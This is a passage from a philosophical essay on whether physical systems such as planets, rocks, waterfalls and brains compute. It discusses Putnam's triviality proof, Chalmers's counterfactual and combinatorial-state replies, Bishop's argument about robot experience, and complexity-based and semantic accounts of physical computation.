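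This matters for Campbell and Yang's table of transitions for the planets, because the bits record only which bar of a ruler a planet is in. The planets don't double anything at each time-step, but rounding is a problem even for steady motion. If a body drifts along a ruler by 0.4 of a bar per time-step, one step will leave it in the same bar if it starts near the beginning, but move it into the next bar if it starts near the end. The same label therefore has two possible successors, even though the speed is known exactly. Shorter bars make the uncertainty smaller in kilometres but don't remove it, because every bar still has an end.

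Campbell and Yang can point out that astronomers predict eclipses from measurements with finitely many digits. These predictions work because the measurements start with more digits than the prediction needs, but errors grow over time and use up the surplus. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that small errors in the positions of the inner planets grow roughly threefold every five million years. A prediction can therefore be accurate enough for a space probe even if no finite table gives the planets' motion from every state.

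They could also use exact numbers instead of bits. Their original definition doesn't require rounding, so the solar system still satisfies it. But this doesn't answer Copeland's demand for an algorithm, because the cellular automaton that was supposed to supply one has finitely many cells. They can then conclude only that the solar system computes a function of real numbers without a finite list of states.

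Digital circuits avoid the problem because engineers design them to. In a common family of logic chips, a gate treats any input below 0.8 volts as low and any input above 2 volts as high, while its output is below 0.4 volts or above 2.4 volts. A NOT gate therefore turns every low input, even one of 0.79 volts, into an output above 2.4 volts. Voltages between 0.8 and 2 have no label, and a clock delays each step until the voltages have had time to leave this range. The gate squeezes each group of states into a smaller part of the next one, whereas the doubling law spreads each group out. Small disturbances therefore disappear at every step, and a finite table can describe the circuit for as long as the hardware works.

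This is a physical difference between a laptop and a planetary system, and it doesn't depend on what anyone uses them for. Some natural systems resemble the laptop in this respect. A nerve impulse regains its full size as it travels along a nerve fibre, so it can serve as a fairly reliable on-off signal. How far a whole brain can be described in this way is an empirical question.

### Determined but not computable

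Another difficulty with keeping all the digits is that even a simple law can then produce something no program can. A real number is *computable* if some program could print as many of its digits as anyone asked for. Real numbers, like functions of whole numbers, far outnumber programs, so almost all of them are not computable. If the doubling law starts from one of these and someone writes down the first digit at every tick, the record will be that number's digits in order. No program can produce that record unless it receives the digits as input.

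Nobody could discover this by measurement, since for any finite string of digits there is a program that prints it. But it means that a deterministic rule with a finite description isn't enough to support Rucker's claim that a desktop machine could emulate any system. The starting state must also have a finite description, or the emulation can only be approximate.

A computable law acting on a computable state can lead to a state that is not computable, as the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981. They studied the standard equation for waves in three dimensions, which describes sound, among other things. They found a starting wave that a program can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. The equation uniquely fixes the wave's later shape, but no program can calculate that shape to arbitrary accuracy. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability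 of solutions* (2022) uses a sharper version, in which the height of the wave at one particular point and time is not computable.

A special case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the wave starts from rest, travels at speed 1, and is the same in every direction, so that its starting height f depends only on the distance from the centre. At time t the height at the centre will be

f(t) + t × f′(t),

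where f′ is the slope of f. The wave converges on the centre, and its slope becomes part of its height there. A program that can calculate the height of f to any accuracy may be unable to calculate its slope, because a tiny ripple can be very steep.

Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, using a different notion of computability. On their notion, a program receives better and better approximations to its input and must produce better and better approximations to the output. They proved that a program can calculate the later wave if the approximations to the starting wave include its slopes as well as its heights. The entry *computable physics* in nLab, an online reference work on mathematics and physics, favours this notion because physicists also work with approximations. On this view, the description of Pour-El and Richards's starting wave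 is incomplete, and they did not find a process more powerful than a computer. Exploiting their wave would also require a real wave that obeyed the equation exactly and, as *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* notes, a way to measure it with infinite precision.

The reply is convincing for waves, but it shows that computability has to be proved separately from determinism. If some law did produce uncomputable results, the system would still count as computing them under the argument's fourth premise. Defenders of that premise would then have to say that a physical system can compute what no Turing machine can.

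### Systems whose long-run behaviour is undecidable

The physicist Cristopher Moore showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces could imitate any Turing machine.

His method stores the machine's tape in the digits of two numbers. The first holds the symbol at the machine's head and those to its right, and the second holds those to its left, starting with the nearest. If the numbers are 0.1011 and 0.01 and the head moves one place to the right, the symbol 1 passes from the first number to the second, and they become 0.011 and 0.101. This move applies the doubling law to the first number and its reverse to the second. A complete step of the machine also changes a few digits near the head. The two numbers can be the coordinates of a point in a square, so each step of the machine corresponds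 to a movement of the point.

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever stop. If stopping corresponds to the point entering a certain region, no program can determine, for every starting position, whether the point will ever get there. Ordinary chaos makes long-range prediction difficult because nobody knows the starting state exactly, but in Moore's systems the difficulty remains even when that state is known exactly.

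But a program can simulate Moore's systems for any finite number of steps. The undecidable questions are about whether something will *ever* happen. They arise because the systems can simulate any Turing machine, so they aren't evidence that the systems fail to compute.

Mathematicians have since found similar behaviour in fluids. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2021), Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas described a steady flow of an ideal, frictionless fluid in which a particle's path can imitate any Turing machine. Their fluid fills a curved three-dimensional space with a specially chosen geometry. In a later paper, Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas found such a flow in ordinary space, but it needs infinite energy. The finite-energy flows they found in a finite space can imitate only machines with limited tape.

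These flows show that nothing in the equations for an ideal fluid prevents it from being universal, but it doesn't follow that storms are universal computers. The flows are very specially designed, and friction slows real air and water. The flows also store an unlimited tape in the digits of a particle's position, which the slightest disturbance would scramble.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

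The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine could calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed instructions with pencil and paper. The *physical* Church-Turing thesis is, roughly, that a universal computer could reproduce anything a physical system can do. If it is true, physics contains nothing like an uncomputable wave. Its main versions differ in their assumptions about finite information.

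Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, proved one version in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980). He considered only deterministic machines that work in discrete steps and have parts above some minimum size. He also assumed that no influence can travel faster than some maximum speed, so what a part does next depends only on a limited neighbourhood. From these assumptions he showed that a Turing machine can calculate anything such a machine can. The proof covers the two lamps, but Gandy deliberately left out systems with continuous quantities, so it doesn't cover planets as Newton describes them.

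Wolfram's version, from *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), is that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. He said this would hold if information had a finite density in space and could travel only at a finite rate. Newtonian physics violates the density condition, since one particle's position can have infinitely many digits.

In *Quantum Theory, the Church-Turing Principle and the Universal Quantum Computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch required that there be a universal machine that can perfectly simulate every system that can exist with finite resources. He argued that classical physics does not meet this requirement because its states form a continuum, while a Turing machine has only a countable set of states. He proposed that quantum physics does meet it if the universal machine is a quantum computer. Quantum computers can solve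 some problems much faster than ordinary ones, but they can compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute.

All three versions either assume finite information or rely on non-classical physics to get it. Whether a finite region of nature contains only finite information is an open empirical question that determinism doesn't settle. Even if the thesis is true, it implies only that a computer could simulate a storm, not that the storm computes.

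### Chance and quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics avoids some of the problems of classical physics. Xia's bodies can fly off to infinity because two point masses release unlimited energy as they approach each other. Baez explains that quantum particles can't do this, because when they are very close together, the uncertainty principle makes their momentum very uncertain, which gives them enough kinetic energy to offset the energy released. In 1951, Tosio Kato proved that the equation for such particles always has a solution. nLab cites a proof that this kind of quantum evolution is computable in Weihrauch and Zhong's sense.

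Whether quantum mechanics is deterministic depends on how one interprets it. The theory describes a system by a *wavefunction*, which changes deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation. On some interpretations, a measurement interrupts this process and produces one of several outcomes by chance. On those interpretations, even the complete state of a radium atom doesn't determine when it will decay. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing interrupts the process, so the theory is deterministic. David Bohm's version is also deterministic, because it adds exact particle positions and a law that determines how the particles move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, nobody has yet extended Bohm's theory to cover all of modern particle physics.

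Chance wouldn't stop a system from computing. Computer scientists also study *probabilistic automata*, whose tables give the chance of each next state. A lamp with a one-half chance of switching at every tick implements a two-state probabilistic automaton. The counterfactual condition still applies, but it now requires that the system would have had the right chances from every state, including states that never occurred. A system can also implement an ordinary automaton with a small chance of error. A laptop still computes even though electrical noise can occasionally flip a bit.

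The three-digit description of the doubling law also looks like a probabilistic automaton, since each reading has two possible successors. However, the chance of each successor depends on how the starting numbers were chosen, and any exact number has only one successor. A lamp with truly random switching has the same chance of switching whatever its exact state, so it meets the condition without any assumption about how it started.

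Determinism therefore matters less than it first appeared to. A system's exact law may be deterministic even though no useful finite description of the system follows a table, as with the doubling law. A noisy circuit may follow a table very reliably even if the underlying physics involves chance. The argument that everything computes could drop determinism and claim that every system governed by strict or probabilistic laws implements *some* automaton, but a system can satisfy this claim just by implementing the automaton with one state.

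### The universe as a computer

A bolder proposal is that nature is digital at the lowest level, so nothing needs rounding. The engineer Konrad Zuse suggested in *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space", 1969) that the universe might be a cellular automaton. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later developed a similar idea, in which space, time and every physical quantity are discrete. Particles would then be patterns moving across the grid. The physicist Richard Feynman was attracted to a simpler, finite kind of physics. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009) quotes his complaint that, under the known laws, a computer needs infinitely many logical operations to work out what happens in even a tiny region of space.

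If Zuse was right, finitely many digits would describe the exact state of any finite region, and a finite table would give the region's next state from its present state and the states of the surrounding cells. That table would also be the privileged description that some pancomputationalists hope to find at the lowest physical level.

However, no experimental evidence supports such a grid, and the idea faces serious physical difficulties. A regular grid has preferred directions, while the known laws are the same in every direction. Another difficulty is Bell's theorem, which shows that no theory can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics while meeting three conditions: influences travel only from neighbour to neighbour and no faster than light, each measurement has one definite result, and experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of the particles they measure.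 To reproduce them, a deterministic cellular automaton would have to give up one of these conditions.

The physicist Seth Lloyd avoids this difficulty by proposing that the universe is a *quantum* computer. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), he estimated that the universe could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. He derived the figure from the energy available, since energy limits how fast a system can pass from one distinguishable state to another. But he counts every such change of state as an operation, so someone who doubts that a falling stone computes could accept the same calculation as a limit on how much can happen in the universe.

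In the dialogue, Müller complains that people who think the universe computes offer an elegant picture but no positive argument for it. Dodig-Crnkovic, who holds that the universe is an unconventional kind of computer, defends the idea as a research programme that may unify the sciences, which is a reason to explore it but not yet to believe it.

Even if a theory of this kind succeeded, we would learn little from it about which systems have minds. On Zuse's picture, the same rule would govern every cell in a storm and every cell in a brain. The difference would have to lie in larger patterns, such as the firing of neurons. A description in terms of those patterns groups many exact states together, so someone would still have to check whether the grouped states follow a reliable table.

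## The stronger claim that every system performs every computation

Unlimited pancomputationalists believe that with the right way of grouping exact physical states together, almost any object will follow almost any automaton's table.

### The pail and the wall

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss proposed an early example in the 1970s, and William Lycan first discussed it in print in 1981. A pail of water looks still but contains a huge number of microscopic processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hinckfuss suggested that some of these processes might, by chance, briefly match the steps of a human mind's program. If they did, anyone who thinks that running the program is enough for a mind would have to say that the pail briefly had a mind.

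John Searle made the bolder claim that his wall was running WordStar. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) explains the reasoning using Microsoft Word. A desktop computer running Word undergoes electrical, thermal and vibrational changes at once. It counts as running Word because the electrical changes have the right pattern, and a machine made of brass cogs would also run Word if its movements had that pattern. A typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, and Searle thinks that with so much activity, some pattern in the wall is almost certain to match the one for Word.

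Sprevak notes that a critic could ask Searle to produce the pattern, and could also suspect that the argument works only for large objects. The first objection is serious. Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of states is so unlikely to follow a complicated table that even 10²⁵ atoms make no real difference to the odds. Searle's claim is plausible only if someone can choose the pattern after seeing what the wall does.

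### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton that has no inputs or outputs. An open system is one that isn't shielded from its surroundings, so his argument covers small objects as well as large ones.

The proof starts from two physical assumptions. The more important is that an ordinary system is never in the same total state twice. Putnam argued that light and gravity from natural clocks constantly reach every such system and change it slightly from moment to moment. Chalmers points out that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he accepts the assumption because the result would be remarkable even if it held only for systems that never repeat a state. The other assumption is, roughly, that physical quantities vary continuously. Putnam used it only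 to argue that the rock's earlier states cause its later ones.

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam divided the seven minutes into seven equal intervals. He then grouped together all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute and called the group s1, did the same for the second minute to get s2, and continued up to s7. These groups don't overlap, because no exact state occurs twice. Finally, he combined s1, s3, s5 and s7 into one large group that stands for A, and s2, s4 and s6 into another that stands for B. The rock now goes through the automaton's states in the right order:

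```
minute beginning    12:00  12:01  12:02  12:03  12:04  12:05  12:06
group of states      s1     s2     s3     s4     s5     s6     s7
two-state machine    A      B      A      B      A      B      A
three-state machine  C      D      E      C      D      E      C
```

The last row shows that the same seven minutes can also match a machine that cycles through three states. Only the grouping has changed. A longer program needs more intervals, each of them shorter, but the method is the same.

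Putnam also argued that being in the A group *causes* the rock to enter the B group. He reasoned that a perfect calculator could predict that the rock would be in the B group a minute later if it knew the laws of nature, the time at which the rock was in the A group, and everything that reached the rock from outside throughout the seven minutes.

Many readers object that s1, s3, s5 and s7 have nothing in common. Chalmers doubts that natural and unnatural groups differ objectively in a way that could settle the matter. Sprevak adds that respectable sciences also group very different states together. For example, a computer can be in the same computational state whether the relevant signals are in one set of components or another. Some philosophers have proposed limits on artificial groupings, but Chalmers thinks the proof has a different fault. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states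 depend on the time. The clock times only pick out the exact states in each group, and the rock could in principle be in those states at any time.

If the proof works, the computations a brain performs do not distinguish it from a rock. The encyclopedia points out that this would also undermine part of computer science. Complexity theorists classify machines by how difficult their computations are, but the classification would be irrelevant to real machines if every object performed even the most difficult ones.

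### Adding inputs and outputs

Besides passing through a series of states, Word takes keystrokes and puts text on a screen. Sprevak explains two ways to require such inputs and outputs of any system said to run Word. If any physical event can stand for a keystroke, the requirement rules out almost nothing, because someone could treat a thin layer at the rock's surface as its keyboard and screen and then apply Putnam's method to that layer. If the inputs have to be real keystrokes and the outputs real text, the wall clearly doesn't run Word.

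Putnam agreed that inputs and outputs can't be just anything, so he drew a weaker conclusion, that any system with the right outputs for its inputs implements *every* automaton with those inputs and outputs. Chalmers illustrates this with two machines that always print 0. One prints it without doing anything else. The other receives a number, does a long calculation to find out whether it is prime, and then prints 0 either way. The machines are indistinguishable from outside, so by Putnam's reasoning a device that implements the first also implements the second.

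This is awkward for computational functionalists. They adopted their view partly to improve on behaviourism, the view that having a mind is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists think that what happens between input and output matters too. But if everything with the right behaviour automatically has the right internal computation, then the same things have minds on both views, and a rock lacks a mind only because it has no sense organs or limbs.

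### Dancing with pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop used Putnam's method to argue directly about experience. He first presented the argument in 2000 under the title "Dancing with Pixies", and Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends it against Chalmers. It concerns a robot that supposedly has experiences from the moment someone switches it on until the moment someone switches it off:

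1. The robot has these experiences solely because its computer runs a certain program on a certain input.
2. The computer's material makes no difference, so the experiences depend only on the series of computational states.
3. Once the input is fixed, the program goes through a single series of states with no branches.
4. Putnam's method can match this series to the states of any open physical system.
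5. Therefore every open physical system has the robot's experiences.

Since the same reasoning applies to any conscious program, a rock would have every experience that a program could produce. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that running a program can't produce experience.

Alan Turing's example of a simple machine illustrates the third premise. A wheel turns by a third of a circle every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights up when the wheel stops in one of its three positions. The wheel's table has six lines, one for each combination of position and brake setting. But if the brake stays off throughout a run, a wheel that starts in its first position goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's mileage counter can match this run if 1 and 4 on the counter stand for the wheel's first position, 2 and 5 for its second, and 3 and 6 for its third. Bishop uses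 a counter because it reliably goes from each number to the next, so nobody can dismiss the match as a fluke.

### Chalmers's reply and a clock with a dial

Chalmers rejects Putnam's proof because the rock fails the counterfactual condition in two ways. The first concerns the steps that the rock actually took. The rock is an open system, affected by its surroundings, so if slightly different light had reached it at 12:01, it might have entered a state outside both groups. Putnam's perfect calculator avoids this problem only by knowing in advance what will reach the rock in the next minute. Chalmers says that using this information is not legitimate, because the rock's present state is supposed to bring about the next one.

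The other failure concerns steps the rock didn't take. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, where C leads to D and D leads to A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's method doesn't match any physical states to them.

Putnam had anticipated a different objection about counterfactuals, which required that if the rock had *not* been in the A group, it would not have gone on to the B group. Testing this requires deciding which imaginary situations are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought such comparisons were too vague. Chalmers's strong kind of "if" doesn't need them, since it covers every situation in which the rock is in the A group.

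He then showed that this condition is much easier to meet than it seems. All that a system needs is a *clock*, meaning a part that dependably goes through a series of states without repeating any, and a *dial*, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The four-state automaton above goes from A to B, from B to A, from C to D and from D to A. A rock with a clock and a dial inside it can implement all of this:

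| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

Each combination of clock reading and dial setting is one physical state. Three states stand for A, and each leads to a state that stands for B. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the rock would have gone from C to D and then to A, as the automaton requires. The clock must never run out of new readings, since otherwise the last column would have no successor. Chalmers thinks many natural systems contain such a clock. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Sprevak says that putting a wristwatch inside an object gives it both a clock and a dial.

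The counterfactual condition therefore doesn't stop ordinary objects from implementing every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind. From each starting state, an automaton without inputs can follow only one path, which eventually repeats. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same series of states as a person, but the person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

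Adding inputs to the automata restricts implementation less than one might expect. Suppose that a system has a memory that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs, as a complete recording would. Anyone who knows the memory's state can work out which inputs the system has received, and so which state any given automaton would have reached. The memory's state can then be labelled with that automaton's state. If the system also has a dial, it meets the counterfactual condition for every automaton whose outputs match its own. The machine that always prints 0 would implement the prime-testing one if it carried a recorder and a dial. By the same reasoning, two people who behave identically would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers admits that this is counterintuitive and that functionalism would still come very close to behaviourism.

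### A wheel with four positions

His solution is to describe minds with combinatorial-state automata, which need a separate physical part for each entry in their list of values. The two lamps that go through 00, 01, 11 and 10 show why the parts have to be separate. Their table also fits a wheel that makes a quarter turn at every tick:

| Wheel position | State | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
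| 1 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The wheel follows the lamps' table from any starting position, so it implements the same four-state automaton. But it has no separate parts A and B. "A is on" only means that the wheel is in position 3 or 4, and "B is on" only means that it is in position 2 or 3, so both describe the same piece of metal. In the lamps, one wire carries B's value to A and another carries A's value to B. Cutting the first would stop A from following B, but B would still respond to A. Nobody could do this to the wheel, because it has no such wires. It therefore doesn't implement the combinatorial automaton that the lamps do.

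Without the rule about separate parts, the richer kind of automaton would be no harder to implement than the simpler kind. In any system that matched the single labels, someone could group all the states whose label starts with 1, call that group "A is on", and do the same for every other entry in the label.

The rule also defeats the trick with the recorder. Suppose a rock has three parts and each part keeps a record of its own past. The first part's next state will then depend only on that part, whereas in an interesting automaton it depends on the others too. The trick works only if each part records the past of all three. But then every record triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. A brain has far more than three parts, and Chalmers calculates that a rock imitating one this way would have to grow larger than the universe within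 a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

He admits his account isn't perfect. These exploding systems are still logically possible, and it seems wrong to say they perform the computation. He suggests also requiring that the same kind of mechanism produce every instance of a transition, but leaves the details open. In other cases, the rule about separate parts seems too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data as space becomes free, so no fixed region corresponds to a given entry.

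Sprevak also argues that the account still doesn't block every argument for triviality, and that it isn't general enough. A Turing machine distinguishes the symbols on its tape, which are data, from the states of its head, which control what happens to the data. Chalmers redescribes the machine as a combinatorial automaton, which puts both in one long list, and Sprevak thinks this loses something important about how the machine works. But even if a Turing machine is more than a list of interacting parts, the wall would still need parts that interacted in the right way to perform the computation.

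### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop thinks all of this is irrelevant to his argument, because he claims only that a rock goes through the same states as the robot's program did on one occasion, not that it implements the whole program. He also claims that going through those states is all that could matter to the robot's experience.

Bishop compares two robots that look at a red square and repeatedly report its colour. The first runs the full program and would have responded differently to a blue square. The second gets its series of states from an ordinary physical object by Putnam's method, so it would have gone through the same series whatever was in front of it. Suppose an engineer deletes, one at a time, the branches of the first robot's program that it doesn't take, until it is as inflexible as the second. If the first robot originally had a vivid experience of red and the second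 has no experience, the deletions must at some point have changed what the first robot experiences. But each deletion removes only instructions that never run, and Bishop finds it implausible that experience could depend on their mere presence.

According to Bishop, Chalmers replied that the two robots differ in an important way, because the first is sensitive to its input while the second "merely acts like a clockwork toy". In Chalmers's own argument about gradual change, silicon chips replace neurons one at a time and the pattern of interaction stays the same. Each of Bishop's deletions changes that pattern, so a functionalist can consistently say that experience survives the chip replacements but not the deletions.

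Bishop answers by supposing that the link breaks between the robot's camera and its frame store, the memory that holds each camera image, and that the frame store holds the image of a red square from then on. The robot is now insensitive to what is in front of it, but its program and the numbers it reads are the same as before. Bishop concludes that its experience must also be the same, like a person's hallucination of red, and that losing sensitivity makes no difference.

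This example doesn't settle the matter, because the robot with the broken link can no longer respond to the world but would still respond if the contents of its frame store changed. Deleting branches removes that remaining capacity. Chalmers makes a similar point about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. That person's brain would still react if something stimulated the visual cortex, so it still has the kind of organisation that matters.

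This still leaves Colin Klein's difficulty that experience presumably depends only on what actually happens. A system without alternatives may not be *thinking*, since thinking seems to involve being able to respond to different things, but that doesn't show that it isn't seeing red. Chalmers acknowledges that Tim Maudlin raised a similar difficulty with an imaginary machine, and says it deserves its own detailed treatment.

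A functionalist could agree with Bishop about the unused branches and still deny that rocks have the robot's experiences. Even if only what actually happens matters, a robot without those branches would be very different from a rock, because the value of one of its memory cells causes the value of another. Someone could divide a rock into as many regions as the robot has memory cells and label each region's changing states to match one cell, but nothing in Putnam's method ensures that the state of one region causes the next state of another. This reply assumes that causation is more than a fact about what would have happened otherwise, which many philosophers dispute.

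### What the causal conditions leave standing

Together, the counterfactual condition and the rule about separate parts give good reason to deny that rocks, pails and walls run the programs of human minds. But they don't limit each system to one complex computation. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several complex automata at the same time.

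His example is a circuit element with two inputs. It gives out more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between in all other cases. What it computes depends on which voltages count as 1:

| Inputs | Output | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 volts | above 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
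| 8 and 1 volts | between 2.5 and 5 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 1 and 1 volts | below 2.5 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

This is an AND gate under the first reading, returning 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate under the second, returning 1 if at least one input is 1. Both readings meet the counterfactual condition, and neither groups unrelated states together. Shagrir describes another element that is an AND gate under both readings. An engineer could combine these elements into a large circuit that runs one program under the first reading and an equally complicated one under the second. The rule about separate parts doesn't prevent this, because it requires the parts of one automaton to be separate from each other but allows two automata to share parts.

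If running the right program is enough for a mind, a circuit of this kind could have two. It could run the same program twice at once, so that one mind saw a red ball while the other saw a blue one. Chalmers isn't troubled by this, because a powerful computer running two AI programs might also have two minds. Shagrir thinks it makes computational functionalism less plausible, partly because the additional minds would be deluded and have no effect on anything. His circuits are very unusual, so they don't support the claim that every system performs every computation. But they do show that the causal facts about a circuit, together with a view about which programs produce minds, could imply that it has more minds than anyone intended to build.

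Refuting Putnam's proof also doesn't refute limited pancomputationalism. The proof relies on the simple mapping account, which most philosophers now regard as untenable, according to *Computation in Context* (2024). Limited pancomputationalists can reject that account too, because they don't need to choose their groups of states after watching what a system does. Campbell and Yang's argument about the solar system even uses the counterfactual condition. The four-position wheel also meets that condition, so the wheel implements a four-state automaton even though it lacks the lamps' two parts. Anyone who wants to deny that planets, wheels and rocks compute at all needs a stricter condition than reliable causation.

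## Stricter accounts of what counts as computing

Some philosophers restrict how physical states may be grouped or labelled, so that planets and storms do not count as computers. Others, for the same reason, require that a computer represent something, have a function or serve a user.

### Grouping only similar states

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith wants a limit on which physical states can stand for the same computational state. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, explains his reasons using a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents:

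| Money held | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | holds 5 cents | holds 10 cents |
| 5 cents | holds 10 cents | gives a Coke, holds 0 |
| 10 cents | gives a Coke, holds 0 | gives a Coke and 5 cents, holds 0 |

Godfrey-Smith argues that a bucket of water could follow this table. Each coin dropped into the bucket puts the water into a new state, and the ripples disturb the air above in a way that depends on all the coins so far. A device at the surface could translate some of these disturbances into "nothing", others into "a Coke" and the rest into "a Coke and change". The bucket would respond correctly to any series of coins, including series that nobody actually inserts, so it meets the counterfactual condition. Godfrey-Smith thinks the right device at the surface could make any sufficiently complex system behave like an intelligent person.

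The similarity condition requires that all the states of a system that stand for one computational state be physically similar. A real vending machine meets this condition because its counter ends up in the same position whether it reaches 10 cents with one coin or two. This requirement rules out the bucket, where one large splash and two small ones leave different ripples that share only a label. The condition compares states within a single system, so a brass machine and an electronic one can still implement the same automaton.

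A laptop meets the condition because all the voltages that count as high lie close together on one scale. A brain probably meets it too, at least where nerve cells either fire or don't. A rock fails under Putnam's labelling, which groups unrelated states together, but passes under a simple description such as "above or below freezing". The solar system also passes, because positions in the same bar of Campbell and Yang's rulers are close together. The condition therefore counts against unlimited pancomputationalism but not against the limited kind.

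The obvious objection is that any two states are similar in some respect, so someone has to say which respects matter. Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if they fit the table and swapping them would not disturb the system's later behaviour. Swapping the vending machine's two ways of holding 10 cents makes no difference, but swapping the bucket's states would change the later ripples, and the device at the surface would need a new list of translations. Schiller's test works only if nobody is allowed to supply that new list. Any such restriction also creates a problem for functionalists, as Godfrey-Smith recognises, because they have often claimed that functional descriptions are independent of physical details.

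### The waterfall that plays chess

In the bucket example, the device at the surface does most of the computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this objection precise using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

His example is a waterfall. The laws of physics take each of its initial states to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, no two initial states lead to the same final state. Suppose someone picks three initial states, numbers them 1, 2 and 3, and wants the waterfall to compute a function that turns these into 3, 1 and 2. They only need to label the corresponding final states 3, 1 and 2. The same method works for any finite number of states, and the numbers could stand for chess positions and good moves.

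Aaronson asks how anyone would get a chess move out of the waterfall. They would need a *reduction*, which is a method for solving one problem with the help of a device that solves another. For example, a machine that can only square numbers can help someone multiply, because

a × b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4.

To multiply 7 by 5, the user adds and subtracts the two numbers to get 12 and 2, then uses the machine to square each result. The user then subtracts 4 from 144 and divides by 4 to get 35.

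A reduction from chess to the waterfall would need efficient procedures for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water and for reading a good move from the final state. Aaronson thinks any such procedures would almost certainly find the move by themselves. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and needs about as much time and memory.

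Complexity theorists have to guard against the same trick when they identify the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They call a problem in P "complete" if every problem in P reduces to it, but they allow only weak reductions, such as ones that use very little working memory. If a reduction could use as much time as the problems in P allow, it could solve the original problem by itself, and every problem in P would be complete. Aaronson recommends a similar rule to philosophers, under which the claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a chess program's has content only if translating between them takes less computing power than either computation does.

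A laptop running a chess program passes this test because turning a board position into keystrokes is easy. A chess player's brain passes too. Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial fails, even though it meets the counterfactual condition, because someone has to work out what the automaton does before labelling the rock's states. The solar system fails as a chess player but passes as a computer of its own motion, because someone who wants to know where Mars will be in a year can wait and measure its position.

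Critics can object that Aaronson has not proved his conjecture and that his test depends on which ways of encoding a problem are reasonable. He answers that every computational problem assumes some encoding. If people always wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would take no work, but this doesn't make factoring an easy problem. Complexity theory also describes how work grows as problems get larger, whereas a chessboard has a fixed size. Perfect play might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as a constant in the theory. Aaronson reasonably replies that growth has usually been a good guide to practical difficulty, though this defence rests on experience rather than a theorem.

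### Computing with meanings

According to the semantic account, a physical state can be a computational state only if it represents something. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan for this was "no computation without representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the semantic account as probably the most popular in the philosophy of mind.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, defends an account with three requirements. The system must implement some formalism, such as an automaton. Some of its physical quantities must represent things in a target domain, such as its surroundings. And the relation between its inputs and outputs must mirror a relation between the things they represent. For example, certain brainstem cells that control the eyes have inputs that represent how fast an eye is moving and outputs that represent where it is pointing. The cells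 add up velocity over time, and the eye's position depends on its velocity in the same way.

On this account, laptops and brains compute, but stomachs, hurricanes, rocks and the solar system do not, because their states don't represent anything. However, Shagrir accepts that every physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances. For example, Galileo proposed that sailors use Jupiter's moons as a clock. The moons might count as computing if their positions represented the time at the sailors' home port.

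Meaning also offers a way to choose between the computations a system implements at the same time. The circuit element that is an AND gate under one reading and an OR gate under another has the same causal structure under both. Shagrir argues from such cases that what the states represent helps determine which computation the system performs.

If computing means manipulating representations, it is unclear why computer scientists study machines that rearrange meaningless letters. Shagrir replies that the mathematical theory of computation is only weakly connected to physical computing, so its definitions needn't settle what a physical computer is. Another problem is that painting a picture involves manipulating representations but doesn't seem to be computing. The encyclopedia reports no agreement on what counts as computing.

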